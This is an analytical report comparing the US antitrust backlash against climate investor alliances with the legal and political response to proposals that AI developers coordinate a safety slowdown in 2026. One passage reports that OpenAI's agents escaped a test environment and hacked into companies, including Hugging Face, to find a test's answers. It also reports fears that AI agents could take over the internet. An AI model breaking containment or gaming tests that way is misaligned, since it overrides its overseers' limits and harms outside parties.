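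A weakness in Kernodle's Clayton Act reasoning is that he added together the stakes of three competing managers, which makes most sense if they were acting together. The total was comparable to a 23% stake that, he noted, the Supreme Court had once found large enough to give a shareholder anticompetitive influence. But a single company, du Pont, held that whole stake in General Motors. The Clayton Act claim may therefore depend on the disputed agreement more than the wording of the law suggests. Kernodle knew of no earlier decision on whether owning shares across an industry can violate section 7, so a higher court could easily disagree with him.

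### Vanguard pays to get out

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, or about 59 cents for each of its more than 50 million investors. It denied any wrongdoing and said it settled solely to avoid the burden and expense of litigation (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Settlement Agreement*, 2026). In a statement, the company said it could put "this distraction" behind it (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Says Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026).

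The other terms matter more than the money. For five years, in its own US funds' dealings with American companies, Vanguard:

- will not urge a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions
- will not nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals
- will not sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of influencing a company
- must tell companies before or at the start of each meeting that its funds don't intend to influence their strategy or operations

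Vanguard also agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network, and to stay out of any organisation that calls for specific emissions targets or makes members commit to climate goals. The agreement names Climate Action 100+, Ceres (a non-profit that organises investors on climate issues) and the asset managers' initiative. Vanguard accepted this ban although no court had found it illegal to join any of these organisations.

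Vanguard gave up little in practice. It had left the asset managers' initiative in 2022 and never belonged to Climate Action 100+. ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit* notes that Vanguard had announced the November before the settlement that its American business was leaving the Principles for Responsible Investment. Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that many of the limits largely match what the SEC already expects of passive investors. Vanguard can still vote its shares and talk to companies about governance and about risks they have to disclose.

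Vanguard also promised the states evidence for their case against the other two managers: documents from up to eight people's files, testimony under oath from up to three employees or executives, and its communications with the climate alliances.

### What remains of the case

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the lawsuit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to throw out a large part of the claims, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. They argue that households who paid more for electricity are too far removed from the coal market to recover damages, because many other businesses and decisions in between affect the price. The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for such indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). The two companies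 filed a further brief in May. The trial is targeted for 2028, according to NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* (2026).

Texas may not lead the case for that long. On 4 December 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reported that Paxton was abandoning several high-profile lawsuits. His elected successor, the Democrat Nathan Johnson, plans to review all the remaining suits and has signalled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones. If Texas withdrew from the BlackRock case, the other twelve states could carry on.

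### Disclosure bodies and truck makers

Officials also pursued organisations that do not invest. In July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, and the Science Based Targets initiative, whose method the British supermarkets wanted their suppliers to use. He was looking for possible breaches of antitrust and consumer protection law. An organisation that only collects data or checks targets has no coal output to restrict, so for an antitrust case Uthmeier would have to argue that it helps its members to collude.

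The truck makers' case resembles the carmakers' case of 2019. In 2023 the main American truck manufacturers agreed to follow California's rules on zero-emission trucks, even if a court later found that the state had no power to impose them. Nebraska sued four manufacturers and their trade association in November 2024, arguing that they had conspired to phase out diesel trucks. The FTC opened its own investigation and closed it in August 2025, after the companies promised to treat the deal as unenforceable and not to make another like it. By then the truck makers had turned against the deal and were suing California, whereas the carmakers had kept their agreement with the state under similar pressure.

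### How the pressure worked without a verdict

Officials spend little to send a document demand, but a firm that receives one has to pay lawyers to search and review its records, even if it has done nothing wrong. The firm may also have to hand over embarrassing emails that plaintiffs can use in a later lawsuit.

The possible damages are much larger than the legal fees. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an illegal agreement cost electricity users $500 million. Triple damages would come to $1.5 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from a single member. Federal antitrust law gives that member no right to make the others pay their share. A firm that saw a 2% chance of this would face an expected loss of $30 million, about as much as Vanguard paid.

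The same rule increases the pressure on the remaining defendants each time one settles. Courts subtract the settlement only after tripling the damages, and the remaining defendants are liable for the rest. If BlackRock and State Street lose, they might have to pay for harm that Vanguard helped cause. The dispute over indirect buyers could reduce this threat considerably by shrinking the damages.

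States also threatened to take away business. A 2021 Texas law bars state bodies from contracting with companies that boycott fossil fuels, and Texas put BlackRock on its list of boycotters in 2022. In March 2024 a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock. That was less than 0.1% of the roughly $10 trillion BlackRock managed, so the lost fees alone can't explain its retreat. BlackRock was probably more worried about damage to its reputation with other conservative clients. It also had a great deal of other business in Texas, including about $500 billion invested in listed Texas companies (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*).

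Officials rewarded firms for leaving. Texas removed BlackRock from the list in June 2025, after it left the asset managers' initiative. Paxton's office ended its reviews of several banks after they quit the banking alliance. In May 2026, Bernd reports, BlackRock's chief executive appeared with the governor of Texas to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Texas was still suing the company at the time.

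A firm that left an alliance stopped adding to the evidence against it, but still faced legal risk for what it had already done. Vanguard had left the asset managers' initiative almost two years before the states sued it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the states also argued that formally withdrawing from Climate Action 100+ "does not change the reality" that the managers' shareholdings threatened competition.

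Most firms gained little from membership. Everyone benefits from slower climate change, but each member bears its own legal costs. A firm could leave and keep its climate targets, as Munich Re did, losing only some good publicity and a say in the shared methods. Each departure also made membership less useful and the remaining members more conspicuous, which helps explain why other insurers left so quickly after Munich Re and Zurich did.

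The exits are strong evidence of a chilling effect where firms gave up legal cooperation, such as sharing methods for measuring emissions. They are weaker evidence where firms gave up promises that a court might have struck down. Firms had much the same reasons to leave whether or not they had broken the law, so the exits do not show which alliances were illegal.

### Protecting energy buyers or punishing climate policy?

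Enforcers say they are protecting people who pay electricity bills. They allege that three investors with large stakes in competing coal companies used their votes to make coal scarce, which raised household bills. Will Hild, head of the conservative group Consumers' Research, told reporters after the Vanguard settlement that executives had wrongly believed in a "halo exception" for good causes. The engineers' case supports Hild on the law. The heads of federal antitrust enforcement under President Biden also rejected any such exception, although they brought no case like the one in Texas.

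The managers think the theory makes no sense. BlackRock called it absurd to claim "that coal companies conspired with their shareholders to reduce coal production", according to Berman Tabacco's *Federal Judge Allows Multi-State Antitrust Action to Proceed*. Index funds also own shares in the utilities that buy coal, so they would lose some of what they gained from a higher coal price. American coal output fell by more than half between 2008 and 2024, and most of the fall came before the managers joined any of the alliances. That timing is good evidence against the claim that they caused coal's long decline, but it does not explain why listed producers did not expand when prices jumped in 2022.

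Some of the critics are conservatives. Ken Buck, a former Republican congressman who supported tougher antitrust enforcement against technology companies, mocked the case in *Paxton's Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025) as a conspiracy "without any documented conspiring". Toth, writing in the conservative magazine *National Review*, warned in *Collateral Damage for the Coal Industry?* that a victory for the states could hurt coal producers and reported that the case had divided the Trump administration. The states' original complaint asked for remedies that included making the managers sell shares, which could lower the value of the companies the states say they want to help.

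The evidence of a political motive is substantial. Every attorney general behind the lawsuit is or was a Republican, the Justice Department tied its support to the president's coal policy, and a career official described the 2019 carmaker investigation as a response to the president's tweets. A political motive helps explain why officials chose these targets, but it doesn't make the legal claims wrong, and Kernodle found the lawsuit plausible enough to continue.

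Democrats have also tried to use antitrust law in climate politics. Michigan accused oil companies of raising costs for consumers by colluding to delay the move to clean energy. A court dismissed the case in September 2026 because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused higher energy prices (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). BlackRock and State Street are making a similar argument about electricity bills in Texas.

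## How have US officials and plaintiffs responded to AI safety cooperation?

US officials have left some room for AI developers to share information about risks, but most have been unreceptive to an agreed slowdown. In the main legal challenge, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs have good evidence that some of the companies were talking to one another about safety, but weaker evidence of an agreement to slow down. It is also hard to see what subscribers had lost by the time they sued.

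### From sharing information to asking for a slowdown

In April 2026, the legal worry was still information sharing. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from copying their technology. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not discuss that project except to say that his division monitored such things. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

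Developers can't rely much on these remarks. A project against Chinese copying protects the companies' own property and suits an administration that wants to stay ahead of China, so it is an easier case than warning rivals about a dangerous model. Assefi was also only filling in, and in late June Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took over direct oversight of the division without any announcement, as Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported.

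Over the summer developers began to ask for more than information sharing. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's pledge to pause, which depended on its competitors verifiably doing the same.

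On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

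Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. Competitors in the United States are generally allowed to lobby the government together, so the statement was probably lawful in itself. But the signatories also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the subscribers' lawyers later cited that line.

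### Amodei's plan and the waiver

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to accelerate its own development, he wrote, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

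1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that they comply.

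Coordination among developers creates the antitrust problem. An agreed limit on speed restricts how rivals compete, even though Amodei stressed that he did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff could describe that as a promise that no developer will lose customers to a faster rival.

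Amodei saw the legal difficulty and wanted the US government to mediate between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A waiver for conversations would cover less than his plan needs, because developers allowed to discuss how fast AI should advance could still break the law by agreeing on a limit.

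Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements and could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption or a new law. Stan dates the reply to two days after Amodei's essay. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### What the subscribers allege

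Three days after Lehane's comment, the subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. Meta is not a defendant, although its chief scientist signed the July statement.

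The subscribers say that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, a court order against the conduct and a jury trial. They argue that an agreement between the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, because a paid subscription is worth less if its models improve more slowly.

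The subscribers object only to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down for safety, which the complaint calls a "shortcut". They accept that a company may slow its own work for safety, as OpenAI did in July, when Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause training. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. The subscribers don't need to allege this, because the engineers' case already prevents defendants from arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, shares the fear and told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The complaint argues that competition allows for responsibility and genuine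 progress. The July signatories said almost the opposite, that competition kept any one developer from slowing down. The signatories know the industry better, but their explanation also gives the companies a motive for the agreement that the subscribers allege.

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. News coverage up to early December includes no formal answer to the complaint and no ruling, so the case still appears to be at its earliest stage.

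### Did the companies agree to anything?

The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not on leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. It alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". This approach could work because Section 1 does not require secrecy or a signed contract, but every piece of evidence has a more innocent explanation.

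| What happened | How the subscribers use it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **July:** AI workers sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Coordination was already taking shape | The signatories were asking the government to act |
| **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay | An offer to competitors | A policy proposal, parts of which depended on government support |
| **The same day:** Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond favourably | Acceptance of the offer | They agreed with the argument without promising to act on it |
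| **14 September:** Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | OpenAI knew the legal risk and went ahead | He meant safety work that needs no exemption |
| **15 September:** Lehane confirms several weeks of joint work | The companies were already coordinating | They were discussing tests or standards, not speed |

Much of the case depends on whether the executives only shared the opinion that AI is moving too fast or agreed to move more slowly because their competitors would do the same. The law is concerned with the second. The public statements don't specify how much the four companies would slow down, when they would start or which models they would hold back. Without such terms, none of the companies could tell whether the others were keeping their word.

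Altman's full reply also looks less damaging than a summary of it. He said OpenAI could begin "providing this confidence" without an exemption. He may have meant letting in outside evaluators, which Amodei had just proposed and which each company can do alone. He may also have meant agreeing on a slower pace, but he did not say so.

Lehane's comment is harder to explain away because it shows that three of the four companies were in direct contact before the essay appeared, though not what they discussed. It leaves out SpaceXAI, so the public evidence against that company is largely Musk's response to the essay.

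In their complaint, the subscribers use the request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. They argue that asking whether the conduct was lawful showed that the companies understood it as coordination, and that going ahead anyway showed intent. They also say they have no objection to companies seeking an exemption, which is awkward but legally consistent, since a lawful request can still reveal what a company knew. But if courts gave such requests much weight, a cautious developer would have a reason not to ask for guidance.

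A judge will probably first have to decide whether the complaint is detailed enough for the case to continue. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. The subscribers can point to admitted contacts between competitors as well as parallel behaviour. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, says the complaint also alleges that a working group had operated since July. If the group existed, its agendas and messages could decide the case. Notes about testing for biological weapons would help the companies, but a discussion of release dates would hurt them badly.

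### What have subscribers lost?

The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, which left very little time for a slowdown to make a chatbot noticeably worse than it would have been. This matters for damages because federal antitrust law requires plaintiffs to show that a violation has already injured their business or property. A court order is easier to obtain in this respect, because plaintiffs need only show that a violation threatens them with a loss.

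Even a small loss per person could add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the alleged deal makes a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, and that 10 million people pay for one. Their combined loss is $10 million a month, or $30 million after damages are tripled. The 5% would be hard to justify, because the subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the deal and put a price on the difference.

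They would also have to separate the deal's effects from other causes of delay. Some delays would come from decisions that each company made alone, which the subscribers accept. The US government caused others. Nolan reports that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A subscriber who waited longer for a better model that summer could more confidently attribute the delay to the government than to a pact among developers.

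The companies can also argue that a subscription buys access to the models on sale that month, with no promise of how fast they will improve. This is fair as far as what subscribers paid for, but rivals also compete on quality, and an agreement to improve more slowly can harm customers without breaking any promise to them. Evidence that nobody slowed down would be a stronger defence, and each major model the four companies have released since September makes it harder to argue that an agreement held them back.

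### What officials objected to

US officials have objected most clearly to a slowdown, or to an antitrust exemption that would permit one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in mid-September FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that wanted more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree to limit development. A company could sincerely want both a law and permission to cooperate until Congress passes it. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious, because the exemption would benefit the companies immediately, while the regulation meant to constrain them might never pass.

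Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors. Amodei had publicly described a much narrower waiver for conversations. An official could reasonably support the waiver and reject the exemption, so it matters which one the companies were really asking for.

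Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition depends on who takes part. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller developers would have time to catch up, weakening the leaders' position. The leaders' position would strengthen if they also wrote safety standards that smaller companies could not afford to meet. Amodei's plan includes common standards, so the accusation that it would protect the leaders has some basis, but it applies more to the standards than to the slowdown.

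Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further than Ferguson. Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so that they could collaborate, arguing that they could use the exemption to collude and stifle competition. As worded, his refusal covers exemptions both for sharing information and for slowing down.

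In mid-September another top US official, unnamed in the summary of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Together with Assefi's April comments on information sharing, this remark about safety collaboration in general suggests that enforcers had not ruled out milder forms of cooperation. Neither official endorsed a slowdown.

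Some critics outside government also separate safety talks from the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for legal protection a ruse, but they think developers can cooperate on safety without that protection and proposed a way to structure the talks until Washington provides leadership.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. His administration nevertheless supported part of what Amodei had proposed. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Outside evaluators are much less of an antitrust problem than a slowdown, because each developer can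 admit them separately, without agreeing with the others on how fast to go.

### An exemption in the defence bill

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei asked for a waiver, senators sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed the attempt on 17 September, when the argument over Amodei's essay had made it more significant. The effort is linked to Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, the California Democrat behind the MONITOR Act.

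The exemption had not become law by the time the subscribers sued. They state in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption and that no agency had compelled the companies' conduct. Any protection Congress passed later would have to be retroactive to September to help the companies in this case, and new laws are not always retroactive.

It is unclear whether the "narrow" exemption would have covered a slowdown. A provision for sharing information about attacks would mainly give legal certainty to work that developers already do, such as the exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum. Amodei's second step would need an exemption that protects agreements to limit progress. Hawley's objection is much more persuasive against that kind of exemption, because competitors could then decide together how quickly customers get better products.

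The two senators' involvement shows that the idea had supporters in both parties, which suggests the government was not united against cooperation. Schiff's own bill would have a federal regulator make release decisions, so a senator can support legal protection for developers without wanting to leave safety to them.

### Attorneys general have a different complaint

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI over the safety of its products. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, and one of the first disputes in the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT's parental controls. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

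These consumer protection cases don't depend on any agreement between developers. They pressure OpenAI in roughly the opposite direction from *Buist*. The states fault a developer for doing too little about safety on its own, while the subscribers in *Buist* fault four developers for allegedly trying to address it together. A company could satisfy both groups by making its own products safer and letting its rivals decide for themselves.

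The states' cases may still make cooperation more attractive. A developer facing lawsuits over harmful answers has a financial reason to learn which safeguards have failed elsewhere, and its competitors have much of that information. They could share it without anyone having to delay a model's release.

### Amodei turns to legislation

In November Amodei published a second essay that relied less on agreement between companies. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but still wanted it to slow down. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken some first steps towards the other elements without waiting for a law or its competitors.

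Amodei also described his earlier plan differently in November. In September, the second step was for frontier companies to coordinate on standards and limits, with government support for the legally difficult parts. Now "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". The change may only be one of emphasis, but it matters legally, because companies that obey a limit on the pace of AI set by law are not conspiring with one another.

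Amodei's later preference for legislation would not undo any agreement the four companies reached in September, but it does make the request for a court order less urgent. The subscribers say they accept both a company lobbying for a law and a company limiting its own models in the meantime.

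## Does the reaction against climate alliances predict the treatment of AI safety cooperation?

The reaction against climate alliances is a fairly good guide to how US officials would treat a coordinated pause, but a poor one to how they will treat information sharing. Officials have already rejected an agreed slowdown, much as they attacked the alliances. But a bill to protect some AI cooperation has more Republican sponsors than Democratic ones, and some writers on the left are as suspicious of an exemption as the Trump administration is.

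### Comparing the two episodes

| Feature | Climate alliances | AI safety cooperation | How alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who claims to be harmed** | People and businesses that pay for electricity | People who pay for chatbots | Very |
| **Who sues** | Thirteen states, with federal support | Four private subscribers | Not very, so far |
| **Who opposes it** | Mostly Republicans | The Trump administration, Senator Hawley, anti-monopoly writers on the left | Partly |
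| **Who supports it** | Mostly Democrats | Members of both parties, for a limited exemption | Not very |
| **Evidence of agreement** | Joining an alliance, then pressing companies in similar ways | Executives' public statements, contacts between rivals | Very |
| **Concentration** | Hundreds of members in some alliances; three large managers in the lawsuit | About five leading developers | AI is more concentrated |
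| **What members gain by staying** | Publicity, a say in shared methods | Warnings about attacks; in a pause, time for safety work | AI developers gain more |
| **National security** | Officials defend coal as a secure source of energy | China is a reason to share information and a reason not to slow down | Partly |

The most important difference for a forecast is who sues. State attorneys general could demand documents from the banks and insurers without suing them, but the chatbot subscribers will normally see the developers' internal documents only if a judge lets their case continue. AI developers therefore do not yet face the kind of pressure that climate alliances faced when they lost members.

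Market concentration makes the legal position worse for AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March and saw no problem with concentration. But US merger guidelines measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Five equal companies would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, which is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

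FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also thinks the developers compete well. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he cited their near-weekly model releases as evidence, and worried more about antitrust risks in chips, energy and construction. That view makes regulators less likely to break up the developers, but it works against a pause, which would stop the releases he cited.

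Some economists are less confident and think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a frontier model is expensive, but each answer costs little to produce, and a company with more users collects more data to improve its next model. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject that conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Neither view helps developers defend a pause, because a pause would remove a lot of competition if competition is strong, and enforcers have more reason to protect competition if it is fragile.

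### The case that climate is a guide

Some of the officials who opposed climate alliances are still in charge. Ferguson chaired the FTC when it backed the states against BlackRock in May 2025, and was still chair in September 2026, when he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and that he said Trump would set AI policy. But the administration later made a similar criticism, accusing the companies of "moat-digging". The overlap is shrinking, though, because the Justice Department's antitrust division has new leadership and Ken Paxton is about to leave office in Texas.

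The evidence is also similar, and may be stronger in the AI case. Most of the states' case against the three asset managers survived the first challenge, even though the states had no direct evidence that the managers had agreed on anything. The subscribers can cite OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with two rivals for weeks. A judge in California does not have to follow a trial judge in Texas, but could well find his reasoning useful.

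Even an early ruling can affect companies that are not in the case. In September 2025, a month after the BlackRock decision, the conservative group Consumers' Research wrote to the federal agencies to celebrate it. According to Columbia Law School's Cynthia Hanawalt, the group stretched the agencies' arguments so far that even an investor's vote for annual emissions disclosures looked suspicious. If the subscribers win an early ruling, opponents of AI safety work could try to stretch it in the same way to cover joint testing.

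Companies may pull back from cooperation before any ruling, because the perception that enforcers might act can deter them, as Lawfare warns. The federal government also has more ways to hurt an AI developer than Texas had to hurt BlackRock, including export controls like those that interrupted access to Fable 5 in the summer. Nothing suggests that those controls were a punishment for Anthropic's views on safety, but a developer that needs federal permission to sell abroad has a good reason to avoid an antitrust fight.

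### The case that climate is misleading

Republicans in Congress investigated climate alliances, but several Republicans there want to protect AI cooperation. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with a companion bill in the House. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists eleven sponsors and cosponsors across the two chambers, seven of them Republicans. One of the seven is Darrell Issa, a longtime member of the House Judiciary Committee. The committee's Republican staff had accused investors of running a "climate cartel".

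The endorsers are just as mixed. They include the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and the Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023. Google is the only frontier developer among them.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects agreements to delay or limit the "development, training, testing" of AI for security reasons, provided that the companies notify the Justice Department first. This goes further than the publicity for the bill, which Schiff and Banks presented mainly as a defence against China, especially against distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which the Ohio Republican Bob Latta offered for the defence bill in June, covered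 only exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate such delays in AI development.

The sponsors' support is weak evidence that Congress would accept a pause. They introduced the bill seven weeks before Dario Amodei's essay turned a slowdown into a political fight, and most of their public statements were about theft and foreign attacks. AIP's science policy tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the Senate bill beyond its introduction.

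AI developers also have more reason to keep cooperating than the investors did. An asset manager lost very little by leaving a climate alliance, but a developer that leaves an information-sharing scheme stops receiving warnings about attacks on its own models. Developers also face lawsuits if their models cause harm, and a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them.

A pause creates the opposite incentive, because the first developer to leave could take customers from those still waiting. Companies with a direct stake in an agreement may therefore still leave it, as the two deals with California show. The carmakers resisted federal pressure because their deal suited them, but the truck makers abandoned theirs once they no longer wanted it.

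Unlike climate alliances, which Democrats mostly defended, AI safety cooperation also faces opposition on the left. A bank under pressure to leave a climate alliance could hope that a future administration would be friendlier, but supporters of a slowdown pact have less reason to expect that. Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, are anti-monopoly writers, and Lina Khan rejected special treatment for climate agreements when she ran the FTC under President Biden.

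Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Trump's support for the AI industry had split the alliance between left and right against Big Tech. The request for an exemption gave the two sides something to agree on again.

### How partisan is AI regulation?

Republican and Democratic voters disagree less about AI than about climate change. The table compares surveys by the Pew Research Center, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Fox News, including Pew figures reported by Tech Brew (2025). The last row gives a 2024 Pew result on climate.

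| Survey | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pew**, June 2025, 5,023 adults | They are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| **Pew**, March 2025, 3,605 adults | They trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| **Annenberg**, February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
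| **Fox News**, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | The US should coordinate with other countries instead of acting independently | About 60% | About 40% |
| **Pew on climate**, January 2024, about 5,100 adults | Dealing with climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress | 59% | 12% |

The parties are 24 points apart on whether the government has done enough about AI, about half their gap on whether climate change is a top priority. The two questions are not equivalent, because it is easier to say that the government has done too little about something than to call it a top priority. But more than half of Republicans want more AI regulation, and very few rank climate change among their top priorities.

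The disagreement grows when a question mentions other countries or trust in the government. The Fox News result is the most relevant to Amodei's hope of global coordination, since six in ten Republicans would prefer the US to act alone. With roughly 400 voters from each party, each party's margin of error would be about five points, so a 20-point gap is too large to be chance.

Trust also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

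Rivalry with China does not seem to turn most voters against AI regulation. In April 2026 a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people in both parties shared the concern and that few people thought either party handled AI better.

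None of these polls included a question about whether competing companies should be allowed to agree on a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want the government to slow it down and still strongly object to four companies doing so privately. Hawley takes roughly that position. He refuses to support an exemption, but in September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

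The parties could also move further apart. Climate was once less partisan, and in 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, promised to cap carbon emissions. If a slowdown becomes known as something Trump opposes, Republican voters may come to oppose it too.

### Is safety a cover for protecting incumbents?

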